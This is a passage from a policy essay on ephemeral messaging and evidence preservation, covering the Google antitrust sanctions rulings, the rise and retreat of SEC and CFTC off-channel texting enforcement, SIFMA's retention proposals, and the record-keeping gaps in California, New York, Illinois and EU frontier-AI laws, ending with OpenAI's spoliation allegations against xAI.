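The first three would have decided much of the case. Mehta granted none of them. In August 2024 he held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he thought he didn't need to rule on its handling of evidence to reach that conclusion. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that the discussion of sanctions takes up three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion.

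Brinkema took much the same approach in April 2025. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on spoliation and its misuse of attorney-client privilege "may well be sanctionable", but she had found the company liable on the evidence she had (Tech Policy Press, *Key Excerpts Judge Rules Google Monopolized Digital Advertising Tech*). She warned that nobody should take this as "condoning Google's failure to preserve chat evidence" (IPWatchdog, *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google*, 2025).

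Part of the contrast comes from who was deciding. Donato had to tell the jurors something before they voted. Mehta and Brinkema were weighing the evidence themselves and could leave the question until last, by which time it no longer mattered to the result. (Brinkema did dismiss one claim, about advertiser ad networks, but it failed because the government hadn't shown that they formed a distinct market. Old chats probably wouldn't have helped much with that.)

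Deciding a case without ruling on intent saves the court work but is a weak deterrent. Google lost both cases but received no additional penalty for the deleted chats. If the government had been about to lose because it lacked evidence of Google's motives, the judges would have had to decide the question of intent. A company choosing its chat settings can't know in advance whether a court will need to decide that question in its own case.

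### Teaching staff not to write things down

Mehta found that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", and criticized its "communicate with care" training. He said he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants (ABA Journal, *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*).

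*Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) describes a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, warned staff against putting frank ideas into documents that opponents might use in court. The memo also announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. The government called the memo an early sign of intent to deprive litigants of evidence.

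Some of this is ordinary legal advice. Lawyers at most large companies tell people not to joke about crushing competitors, and a careless phrase can mislead a court. The advice looks worse when it comes with a tool that erases whatever people say in the less formal channel. Even so, Rule 37(e) applies only to information that existed and was lost, so it doesn't cover a worry that an employee raises in a corridor because her training taught her not to type it. Edelman also warns anyone reading the surviving documents that they may be the ones their authors were happy for a court to see.

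### Demands from competition authorities

On January 26, 2024, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC announced that they were rewriting their standard preservation letters and document demands to explicitly mention collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging. The change covered grand jury subpoenas and "second requests", the long document demands the agencies send when they examine a merger closely. The agencies said the duty to preserve these messages was not new, and that failing to produce them could lead to obstruction charges.

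Even if the duty already existed, the new wording matters, mainly in arguments about intent. After Noland, a company that has received a letter mentioning disappearing messages will struggle to persuade a judge that it overlooked the auto-delete timer. A company's own lawyers can also use the letter's sentence about Signal to persuade a reluctant executive. But an agency sends these letters only when it is already investigating a company or reviewing a deal.

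The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can fine a company for deleting messages without going through a court. In March 2023 it inspected the premises of International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company, during an investigation into a suspected fragrance cartel. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. In June 2024 the Commission fined the company €15.9 million for obstruction. It had considered a fine of 0.3% of the company's worldwide turnover appropriate, but halved it because the company cooperated.

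The Commission didn't have to establish that there had been a cartel or that the messages would have proved one. One employee's deletion of the messages was enough, whereas an American judge considering the severe sanctions in Rule 37(e) would have had to decide whether the employee's intent could be attributed to the company. EU law allows a fine of up to 1% of turnover for obstruction, so the penalty could have been more than six times as large. The penalty was for deleting evidence during an inspection, and a chat that had disappeared under an ordinary timer the week before would have raised a different question.

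### Messages on employees' own accounts

The fragrance employee's messages were on a phone that inspectors could examine. In an American lawsuit, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A company possesses what is on its own servers. Whether it must produce messages in an employee's private account depends on whether it has "control" of them, and federal courts disagree about what that means. Some require a legal right to obtain the messages, for instance under an employment contract. Others, including the federal courts in New York, require only the practical ability to get them, which is easier to show.

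In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for work-related direct messages that OpenAI's employees had sent on X. OpenAI replied that it did not control the messages because section 980 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to request access to employees' personal social media accounts.

According to SDNY Blog, no earlier decision had considered whether that law blocks discovery of work messages in federal court. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held that it does not. She read the statute as barring employers from demanding continuing access to an account, for example through a password, as a condition of employment. On her reading, OpenAI could still ask employees for the messages they had sent for work, collect them and produce them. Otherwise, she reasoned, any California company could permanently hide its messages by having staff send them from "personal"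 accounts.

This seems right about the statute's purpose. An employee who searches her own account and hands over twelve messages about training data keeps her password and private life to herself. But the method depends on her honesty and diligence, much like the forwarding rule in the pump manufacturer example. If she refuses, the other side may have to subpoena her directly. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, though SDNY Blog notes that New York has a similar privacy law, so employers outside California may face the same argument.

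Control probably matters for preservation too. According to the committee's notes to Rule 37(e), a party may lose information through no fault of its own because the information was outside its control. A company that can collect its employees' work messages from X will find it harder to make that argument, and it should instruct staff in its legal holds to keep those messages.

### Before anyone sues

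The preservation duty's main weakness is that it starts late. In Noland the judge wrote that neither "the mere existence of a potential claim" nor a distant possibility of litigation triggers it. Litigation need not be imminent, and the test is what a reasonable party would have foreseen, so a company can't avoid the duty by refusing to think about the risk. But for most decisions at most companies, litigation is far too remote a prospect to trigger the duty.

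Even in WeRide, a properly run legal hold would have saved only part of the record. If AllRide had no reason to expect the claim until WeRide sued on November 29, 2018, and had switched off deletion that day, the 90-day timer would already have erased everything from before August 31, including the emails from Huang's first two weeks in the job. With a 24-hour timer like Google's, AllRide would have had only one day of chats, and none from October, when it made the video.

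The gap is wider where the harm takes longer to appear. If engineers at an AI developer argue in March about whether a test result is serious enough to delay a release, and someone is hurt in November, the duty to preserve evidence will usually begin in November or later. A chat with a 30-day timer would have disappeared in April. In that case, a court could not draw an inference from the loss under Rule 37(e).

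If an engineer writes that a product will probably injure customers and the company will be sued, that message may itself make a lawsuit foreseeable, and a judge might well decide that the duty to preserve messages began then. But most doubts are vague when people first express them, and a vague doubt suggests only a distant possibility of a lawsuit. Dating the duty from the warning also gives staff another reason not to write the warning down.

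Large companies face so many lawsuits that they are nearly always under some duty to preserve evidence, but each duty covers only what is relevant to a particular dispute. For example, OpenAI must keep messages that bear on the New York Times' copyright claims. That suit does not require it to keep messages debating whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless they also bear on those claims.

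The committee that wrote Rule 37(e) accepted limits of this kind deliberately, because it worried that companies were spending too much on keeping everything for fear of sanctions. That concern is sensible in a rule about fairness between two litigants, since neither has much claim to records from before their dispute. The rule leaves the protection of any wider public interest in those records to retention rules and to softer pressure such as the ECCP.

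## The SEC and CFTC abandon the campaign, 2025–2026

The SEC and CFTC stopped imposing large texting fines in 2025, and in 2026 the SEC disavowed its own cases. But it held firms to the terms of their earlier settlements, and the rules those firms had broken still applied.

### Firms that settled too early

The 12 firms that settled with the SEC in January 2025 got easier terms as well as smaller fines. Unlike the earlier orders, theirs generally didn't require them to hire a compliance consultant or to tell the SEC whenever they disciplined an employee over texting.

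The bigger difference for brokers was that the SEC structured the January orders to avoid disqualifying anyone from FINRA membership, which a broker needs to stay in business. The undertakings in the earlier orders disqualified a firm automatically. It then had to apply to remain a member and accept a "heightened supervision plan", with extra training, record-keeping and examinations. Cook and Ruppert write in *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* that 77 FINRA members settled on such terms between 2021 and 2024. FINRA, which Cook runs, normally handles fewer than five such applications a year.

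Sixteen firms subject to earlier orders asked for the same treatment. They wanted a one-time audit in place of a two-year consultant process, and an end to reports on discipline and FINRA's heightened supervision, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC denies bid to modify 16 firms texting fine orders* (2025). In April 2025 the SEC refused, by two votes to one. The majority held that only compelling or extraordinary circumstances justify reopening a settlement, and that another firm's better deal does not qualify. It called the firms' complaint "settlor's remorse". In June the SEC also turned down requests from Perella Weinberg and the rating agency Kroll, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC denies requests to modify more texting settlements* (2025).

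The majority's concern about finality was reasonable, since few cases would stay closed if every more lenient settlement reopened the earlier ones. Peirce, who dissented, accepted that the firms had not met the usual test for changing a final judgment. She thought the SEC could still help them under its own rules of practice, and she objected that it had never explained why firms with the same violation got such different remedies.

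The SEC never had to explain itself. Apex Clearing, one of the firms it refused, appealed to the Fifth Circuit and argued that an agency must treat like cases alike. The result in *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) depended on which cases counted as alike. Apex compared itself with the January settlers, but the court compared it with other parties that had asked to modify a settlement. It found that the SEC had treated Apex much as it treated them, and ruled against Apex in August 2026. By then the SEC had been publicly disparaging the whole campaign for months.

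FINRA was more accommodating. In May 2025 it announced that it would cut back the supervision plans, so firms that had settled earlier would mainly have to complete the SEC's undertakings and send FINRA proof. Its rules did not allow it to abolish the plans, and it kept the right to examine the firms' record-keeping.

### The CFTC's sprint

Caroline Pham, who had dissented from two of the CFTC's off-channel cases in 2024, was the agency's acting chairman by March 2025. She complained that its docket was filling up with technical breaches that had harmed nobody, some of them nearly a decade old, and offered firms an "enforcement sprint" to resolve them. A firm under investigation for a compliance failure could submit a plan for fixing it and a settlement offer based on comparable cases from the past decade. Matters involving fraud, customer harm or market abuse did not qualify.

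The CFTC (2025) announced six orders against 10 firms on September 4, with penalties totaling $8.325 million. Three of the orders concerned off-channel messages. SMBC Capital Markets, Santander and BNY each paid $500,000.

Banking Dive contrasted these penalties with the $75 million the CFTC had fined several large banks and the $100 million it had fined Bank of America, which are 150 and 200 times as much. BNY may be the most telling example, because it had paid the SEC $40 million over similar conduct a year earlier, though under different rules.

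Cooperation, for which all three got the maximum credit, explains some of the drop but probably not all of it. *The CFTC's Completion of "Enforcement Sprint" Offers Insight* (Howell, McGinley and colleagues) reports Pham's complaint that CFTC penalties had reached 10 or 20 times their historical level. Reversing an increase of that size would bring a $75 million penalty down to between $3.75 million and $7.5 million. Cooperation credit would then have to cut the penalty by a further 87% or so, at least, to reach $500,000. The CFTC seems to have decided that these breaches were minor and set the penalties accordingly.

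The CFTC still treated them as breaches. BNY must carry out an independent consultant's recommendations, and Santander must audit its own compliance. But the agency had little interest in bringing more such cases. It closed about half of its open enforcement matters during the year, according to Paul Weiss' *CFTC enforcement 2025 year in review*. Pham had also just become the only commissioner, so no other commissioner could dissent.

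### The SEC disowns its cases

The change came more slowly at the SEC. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, said in a speech that autumn that some past record-keeping cases had consumed resources out of proportion to any harm to investors. ThinkAdvisor's *6 must know tips for compliant texting* (2025) reported that the SEC was still issuing texting fines, at a slower pace. That seems to be wrong, or at least to refer to something other than the sweep, because two Milbank lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in March 2026, found no similar SEC action after January 2025.

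In April 2026 the SEC published its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog reproduced, and used the announcement to criticize the previous commission's work. The SEC counted 95 off-channel actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, and grouped them with seven cases about the registration of crypto firms and six about who counts as a securities dealer. It said the cases had "identified no direct investor harm", had brought investors no benefit, and showed a misallocation of resources and a misinterpretation of the securities laws.

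The complaint about resources is a matter of priorities, and a reasonable person could agree with it, because staff who are reading bankers' texts have less time to investigate Ponzi schemes.

The accusation of misinterpretation is much harder to accept for the texting cases. Nearly all of the firms had admitted failing to keep messages the rules covered, and a federal judge had endorsed the SEC's reading of the broker-dealer rule only two months before. The accusation may have been aimed mostly at the crypto and dealer cases. By then the SEC had dropped seven crypto lawsuits but was still litigating an off-channel charge.

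The SEC had also lost messages itself. In 2025 its inspector general reported on the loss of text messages belonging to Gensler, who chaired the agency for most of the sweep. Global Relay's *Off channel communications* says the SEC will pay the crypto exchange Coinbase $150,000 after a freedom of information request revealed deleted agency texts. These losses help Peirce and Uyeda's argument in the Qatalyst case that hardly any organization can meet a standard that its policies "always" be followed, though they don't excuse a bank whose managers ignored their own policy for years.

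### Whether missing messages can hide harm

The SEC's lawyers probably found "no direct investor harm," but they had no need to look for it, because a record-keeping charge doesn't require that an investor was harmed.

A finding that messages are missing is weak evidence about whether anyone was injured. Two brokers might text their clients on WhatsApp and delete everything, one giving honest prices and the other talking retirees into a worthless bond. If the SEC finds only that the texts are gone, its finding is the same in both cases and identifies no harm in either.

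The finding has some value because the staff read a great many messages that had survived on people's phones. If fraud had been common in those messages, the SEC would presumably have brought fraud cases. But people have the most reason to delete incriminating texts, so the surviving messages probably look more innocent than the full set.

The word "direct" also matters, because a missing message damages an investigation first and harms investors only if the investigation then fails. In 2021, JPMorgan admitted the harm to investigations. Hardly anyone can prove the harm to investors, because that would require knowing what the lost messages contained.

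This argument, however, could justify a penalty of any size, because it relies on harm that nobody can observe. Defenders of the campaign should be able to point to cases in which off-channel messages did conceal something from investors, and the SEC was in the middle of one such case.

### *SEC v. Arete*

The SEC alleges that several brokers at Arete Wealth Management recommended shares in an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud, and did not tell investors how their own pay was tied to it. According to the complaint, the brokers used text messages to conceal these solicitations. If so, the texts helped hide a sale that cost investors money. The SEC charged the brokers with fraud, among other things, but charged the brokerage only with failing to keep the messages.

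Arete asked the court to dismiss that charge. It argued that "business as such" is unconstitutionally vague, that no court had interpreted the phrase, and that the SEC had given firms no meaningful guidance on it. It also cited the criticisms made by Atkins, Peirce and Uyeda.

In February 2026 the judge refused. The judge found it hard to imagine what "as such" could refer to except broker-dealer matters, and readily found that the texts fit that description because they dealt with customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising. The commissioners' criticisms did not alter the result, because wanting to modernize the rules does not change them, and for now "the rules say what they say". The judge did throw out one of the fraud theories, that hiding the conduct in off-channel texts was itself securities fraud.

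The decision gives firms a little of the guidance they had been asking for. It confirms that the phrase covers texts soliciting customers, which few people doubted, and suggests that the phrase is clear enough to enforce in an obvious case. It doesn't help much with a text saying that a colleague is "not coping". Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue.

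Individual brokers have more reason to worry, because the judge allowed a charge that the brokers had aided the firm's violation. The judge inferred that they knew nobody would keep the texts from their efforts to avoid the firm's review. The Milbank lawyers warn that this leaves open whether any decision to move a conversation off-channel could count as aiding a violation.

When the SEC amended its complaint in April 2025, it could have dropped the record-keeping charge but kept it. So the SEC seems to have retreated less than its rhetoric suggests. It no longer sweeps the industry for missing texts, but it will still charge a firm over them when it suspects they were part of a fraud.

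FINRA has a lower threshold. In January 2026 it fined the brokerage Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over off-channel messages, 50% more than each bank paid in the CFTC's sprint. A later commission could also resume the old policy without changing the rules, so a firm would be rash to dismantle its archive because of the April statement.

### Two proposals due in October

Only new rules would give firms lasting relief. In July 2026 the SEC added two proposals to its regulatory agenda, one to amend the broker-dealer rule and one to amend the adviser rule. Sidley notes that the SEC marked both "deregulatory", a label from a 2025 executive order that tells agencies to find ten regulations to repeal for each new one. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the broker-dealer proposal would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", and that both proposals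 were due in October.

As of early December 2026, neither appears to have come out. Agencies often miss the target dates on these agendas, so the delay may mean very little. The SEC has moved ahead with other items on the same list. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reported that the agency proposed cutting back disclosure of executive pay in November. PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Broker Record-Keeping Rules Amid Million-Hour Burden* lists a proposal on the custody of client assets, open for comment until December 7.

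The existing rules will bind firms until the SEC has published the texting proposals, taken comments and adopted final versions. The word "deregulatory" indicates only the direction of the change. The SEC could shorten the retention period, limit the subjects or the people covered, or exempt informal chat altogether, and these options would have quite different effects on what an investigator could later find.

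### What the industry wants

The most detailed plan comes from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main trade group for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), an October letter to Atkins, calls for a uniform three-year retention period. Advisers must now keep records for five years. The proposal would also end a requirement that cloud companies storing brokers' records file written promises with the SEC, which some refuse to do.

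SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* mainly proposes narrowing what firms must keep. As Gibson Dunn summarizes it, a broker-dealer would have to keep written messages to customers and prospective customers, and messages among its registered staff (roughly, the people licensed to deal in securities), only if the content relates substantively to the firm's securities business. The proposal would drop the phrase "business as such" and expressly exclude trivial material such as emojis.

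This would settle many of the doubtful cases, though some of them badly. Suppose two back-office clerks notice that a customer's money is missing and message each other about it. If neither is registered, the rule would not cover their messages, even though an investigator would very much want to see them.

SIFMA's letter of May 2026 later described a further cut to the internal messages firms must keep, but its wording is confusing. It says that firms should keep an internal message only if it passes between two or more people, at least one of them registered. It then says that this would exclude one-to-one messages between a registered person and a colleague, even though two people meet the "two or more" condition. If one-to-one messages are excluded, two brokers on the same desk could text each other prices, a client's complaint and a plan to sell bank shares, and the firm would not have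 to keep any of it.

SIFMA's *Communications Retention Rules* also calls for a safe harbor, under which a lapse would not automatically make a firm liable if it had established and maintained reasonable policies and procedures. This would probably have protected Qatalyst, which spent years training and fining its own staff. Whether it would also have protected the big banks depends on what "maintained" means. If the safe harbor covered an unchecked policy like Goldman Sachs's, firms would lose most of their reason to enforce their policies.

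Advisers and fund managers have asked for changes too. In May, the Investment Company Institute's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) announced a joint letter with the Investment Adviser Association calling for an update to the adviser rule.

### SIFMA's survey

To support its request, SIFMA surveyed its industry and sent the SEC the results in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026).

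| | Broker-dealers and dual registrants | Investment advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages kept per day | Hundreds of thousands to 28 million | 96,000 to about 8 million |
| Storage cost per year | $80,000 to about $37 million | About $500,000 to more than $10 million |

Among the other findings, 44% of firms had never permanently deleted messages that they themselves had judged unnecessary to keep. Firms used between three and more than 50 outside vendors to capture messages. Limiting retention to messages sent to or from registered people would cut the volume by 15% to 45%, and narrowing the rule for internal messages would cut it by 10% to 45%. (The two cuts must overlap, since many messages among unregistered staff are also internal, so one can't add them together.)

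These figures may be unreliable. SIFMA is lobbying for the changes that its surveys support, and it calls the surveys "small" and "informal". It doesn't say how many firms replied, so the 44% could be four firms out of nine. Firms with the largest bills also had the most reason to reply.

SIFMA's figure for the number of messages large firms keep each year is more than 140 times too high. It writes that they keep 28 million on a typical weekday and therefore "over 1 trillion" a year, but 28 million a day over about 250 working days is 7 billion. Its figure for smaller firms, 250 million a year from 1 million a day, is correct.

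The expected savings are also smaller, in percentage terms, than the reductions in volume, which makes sense because archives have fixed costs. The largest firm to respond expected the registered-person limit to save it $3.5 million to $5.5 million a year. If this is the same firm that spends $37 million on storage, which SIFMA doesn't say, it would save 9% to 15% of its bill. The retention period might matter more for advisers, who estimated that keeping messages for three years, instead of their usual six, could cut costs by up to half.

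The 44% shows that many firms keep more than they think they must, but not necessarily because they fear the SEC. A firm might keep everything because it is often sued, or because sorting messages costs more than storing them. SIFMA blames ambiguity and the risk of enforcement, which probably explain part of this after $2.3 billion in penalties. Its claim would be stronger with figures from before 2021 for comparison.

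The SIFMA survey suggests that the SEC underestimates how long brokers spend keeping records. SEC staff estimate in the Federal Register (2025) that a broker-dealer spends an average of 254 hours a year keeping the records that Rule 17a-4 requires. SIFMA's respondents reported 2,000 hours at smaller firms and 42,320 at a large one, on messages alone. Many of the roughly 3,300 registered brokers are small, which may pull the average down. But 254 hours each comes to about 838,000 hours for the entire industry, and 20 firms like SIFMA's largest would exceed that total. Either SIFMA's members are counting very generously or the SEC's estimate is far too low. I would be surprised if generous counting explained the whole gap.

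### What the campaign achieved

The campaign changed what firms spend and store. Several of SIFMA's respondents had hired more people to handle message retention. Cook and Ruppert give several reasons for relaxing the supervision plans, including that FINRA had examined some of the settling firms, read consultants' reports and seen significant work to fix the problem.

All of this is evidence of effort, but it is much harder to tell whether bankers now text less about business on their own phones. In the CFTC's sprint, SMBC's violations ran until 2023, well after the first large fines, and the announcement gives no end date for Santander's or BNY's. Three firms are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the early penalties didn't bring every firm into compliance.

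The effect on catching fraud is also unclear. The SEC's April 2026 statement describes many fraud cases but does not indicate whether archived texts helped build any of them. A fair test would count the investigations in which a message from the new archives supplied important evidence, and compare that number with the cost of keeping the other messages.

Some of the conversations may have moved to phone calls. A banker who calls a colleague instead of texting leaves no message to archive, and unless the CFTC's rules on oral communications apply, there may be no record of the conversation. In that case the firm would comply fully, but investigators would have less evidence than before, because they can sometimes recover texts from a private phone. Neither the SEC's statement nor SIFMA's survey gives figures on how often this happens.

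The regulators' files should contain better evidence. Under the pre-2025 settlements, each firm's consultant had to return after a year to assess how well the firm was preserving its messages, and the firm's internal auditors had to check separately. An anonymized summary of those reviews could show whether off-channel texting had declined, and at which kinds of firm. The SEC cited none of the reviews when it concluded that the cases had produced no benefit for investors.

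## What AI developers must keep, and how they handle messages, 2024–2026

While the SEC was planning to narrow its message rules, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union began to enforce its own. These laws require developers to write a good deal about safety and publish much of it, but none expressly requires them to keep the messages in which their staff decide what to write.

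### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

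A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

- a safety framework, which it must publish, follow and review every year;
- a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part;
- a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, which it sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months;
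- a report to the same office on any critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovering it.

These are all finished documents. The law's transparency provisions set only one retention period. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. This clause doesn't apply to developers that make no redactions, and it doesn't cover the drafts and arguments behind the document.

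Two other provisions relate more closely to what staff say to each other. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Good faith depends on what people at the company believed at the time, and their messages would often be the best evidence of that. This gives an honest developer a reason to keep its chats and a dishonest one a reason to delete them, but the law does not require either to keep them.

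The other is the duty to follow the framework, which must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. The law doesn't require developers to promise in their frameworks to keep a record of each release decision, but the state could fine a developer that made that promise and broke it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers to public safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes in its comparison of the four laws that these reports must reach the company's leaders. These rules make it more likely that someone will put a serious warning in writing, but doubts that an engineer shares with a colleague in an ordinary chat would usually not go through the channel.

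### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and has the same five-year rule for redacted information, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

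The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can pass them to other government bodies, but the public can't obtain them under the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties apply when a large developer:

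- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a forbidden statement about risk;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

The RAISE Act's four grounds for a penalty don't include losing the unredacted information. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a redacted document complies only if the original still exists, but the Act doesn't say so. Its one retention rule may therefore carry no penalty. METR's summary of California's penalty clause lists the same four grounds, so SB 53 probably has the same gap.

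The New York office can also make rules to implement the law, and may consider further "reporting or publication requirements". It could use this power to require more detail after an incident, but a rule about keeping staff messages would be harder to justify, since keeping a message is neither reporting nor publishing it.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must examine whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued its transparency reports. METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor doesn't judge whether the models are safe.

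The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. If a model is in use for three years, the retention period is eight years, compared with the three years a broker-dealer must keep a text. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who may ask for access to the unredacted report. Failing to get an audit is itself a violation, and METR describes the fines as similar to California's.

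The audit is the only provision in the three state laws that might let an outsider see internal messages. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, although it can insist on precautions such as having the auditor read material on its premises. If the framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that the committee did so, and that evidence might be a chat. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and could criticize a release process that left no record. But METR describes no duty to keep chats until the audit, so the developer might have deleted them by then.

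### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its usual threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way. The duties began in August 2025, and the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

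Signatories to the Code give the AI Office their safety framework and, before they put a model on the EU market, a report on that model. According to METR's comparison, a large developer's transparency report in California summarizes what the developer assessed and found, but a signatory must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. This justification is closer to giving reasons for a decision, though the developer can write it after deciding.

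Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports include an analysis of the root cause and the chain of events, and signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years.

Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter probably comes closest to covering deliberations. Under it, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. A short note of each decision would probably satisfy it. The Code also encourages companies to let staff challenge risk decisions openly, but staff could do so in a chat that automatically deletes its messages.

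Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the American penalties.

| Law | Retention period | Who sees the documents | Maximum penalty | Internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Five years for redacted information | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | $1 million per violation | No express duty |
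| RAISE Act (New York) | Five years for redacted information | The public; the new state office, which may share reports with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No express duty |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audit report: the model's deployment plus five years | The auditor; the state; the public, with redactions | Similar to California's | Only what an auditor needs and can still find |
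| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Incident documentation: at least five years | The AI Office; the public, sometimes in summary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Key decisions, but no express duty to keep chats |

In the earlier example, engineers argue in March about a worrying test result, in a chat with a 30-day timer. If the company then released the model, its transparency report in California and New York would summarize the risk assessment, but people outside the company might never learn of the argument. An Illinois auditor who arrived the following January could interview the engineers but couldn't read the deleted chat. The AI Office could ask for a record of the decision and the company's reasons for it, but whether that record mentioned the engineers who disagreed would depend on who wrote it.

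### Audits and controls in Washington

The federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a set called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

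Those standards may affect what records the companies keep. In financial auditing, a company usually shows that a control works by producing evidence of who approved what and when. If the January standards apply the same approach to model releases, the six companies would have to document their approvals, but they could do so with a signed form and still delete the discussion. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that broke the promise would not be breaking a retention rule.

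Legislative proposals have focused on testing. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that evaluators would need no license and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither term concerns records, but the bill would also override some state laws, and the American retention periods described above are all in state laws. Anthropic said the wording was imprecise and that it would rewrite it.

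Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. An evaluator who was in the right meeting might hear the arguments about a release as they happened, which could be more informative than reading an archive. But this would leave later investigators no record unless someone took notes.

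### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

The most detailed public account of how a frontier developer handles its messages probably comes from OpenAI's lawyers, describing xAI. Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that the deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone had unfairly shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) told the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, that xAI was systematically and intentionally destroying evidence.

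OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. These are a rival's allegations, and the witness now works for the rival. He made the following claims:

- Disappearing messages were the default way to communicate at xAI, and John Hering, an investor in the company and a friend of Musk, told him to use them as soon as he was hired.
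- Senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and he saw employees at every level using it.
- He communicated with Musk about business only on Signal and XChat, X's own messaging service, and Musk set the messages to delete within a week.
- The more sensitive the information, the sooner the message disappeared.
- He didn't recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in a separate case.

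If this is accurate, xAI's practice went well beyond what the SEC found at the banks. xAI's managers would have been following instructions, while managers at Goldman Sachs ignored their firm's policy against texting.

The claim about sensitive messages is the most damaging, but it has two possible explanations. OpenAI argues that staff recognized which messages would hurt the company in court and set those to delete soonest. A company worried about leaks or hackers would also give its most confidential messages the shortest timers. The witness did say that Musk preferred short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved". He based this on his dealings with Musk, and the brief quotes no message in which Musk gives that reason.

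Even if every claim is true, xAI broke its preservation duty only if the duty began before the messages disappeared. OpenAI suggests that Musk probably expected a lawsuit as early as June 10, 2024, when he attacked the Apple deal on the day of its announcement. That seems early, because his threat that day was to ban Apple devices from his companies. He publicly threatened legal action in August 2025. By then the witness had been gone for more than two weeks, so with a one-week timer all his messages with Musk would already have disappeared. OpenAI therefore needs an earlier date, and it has a reasonable argument for one, because a company that plans to sue knows about the lawsuit before anyone else does. The separate case against OpenAI also required xAI to preserve messages, at least those relevant to that dispute.

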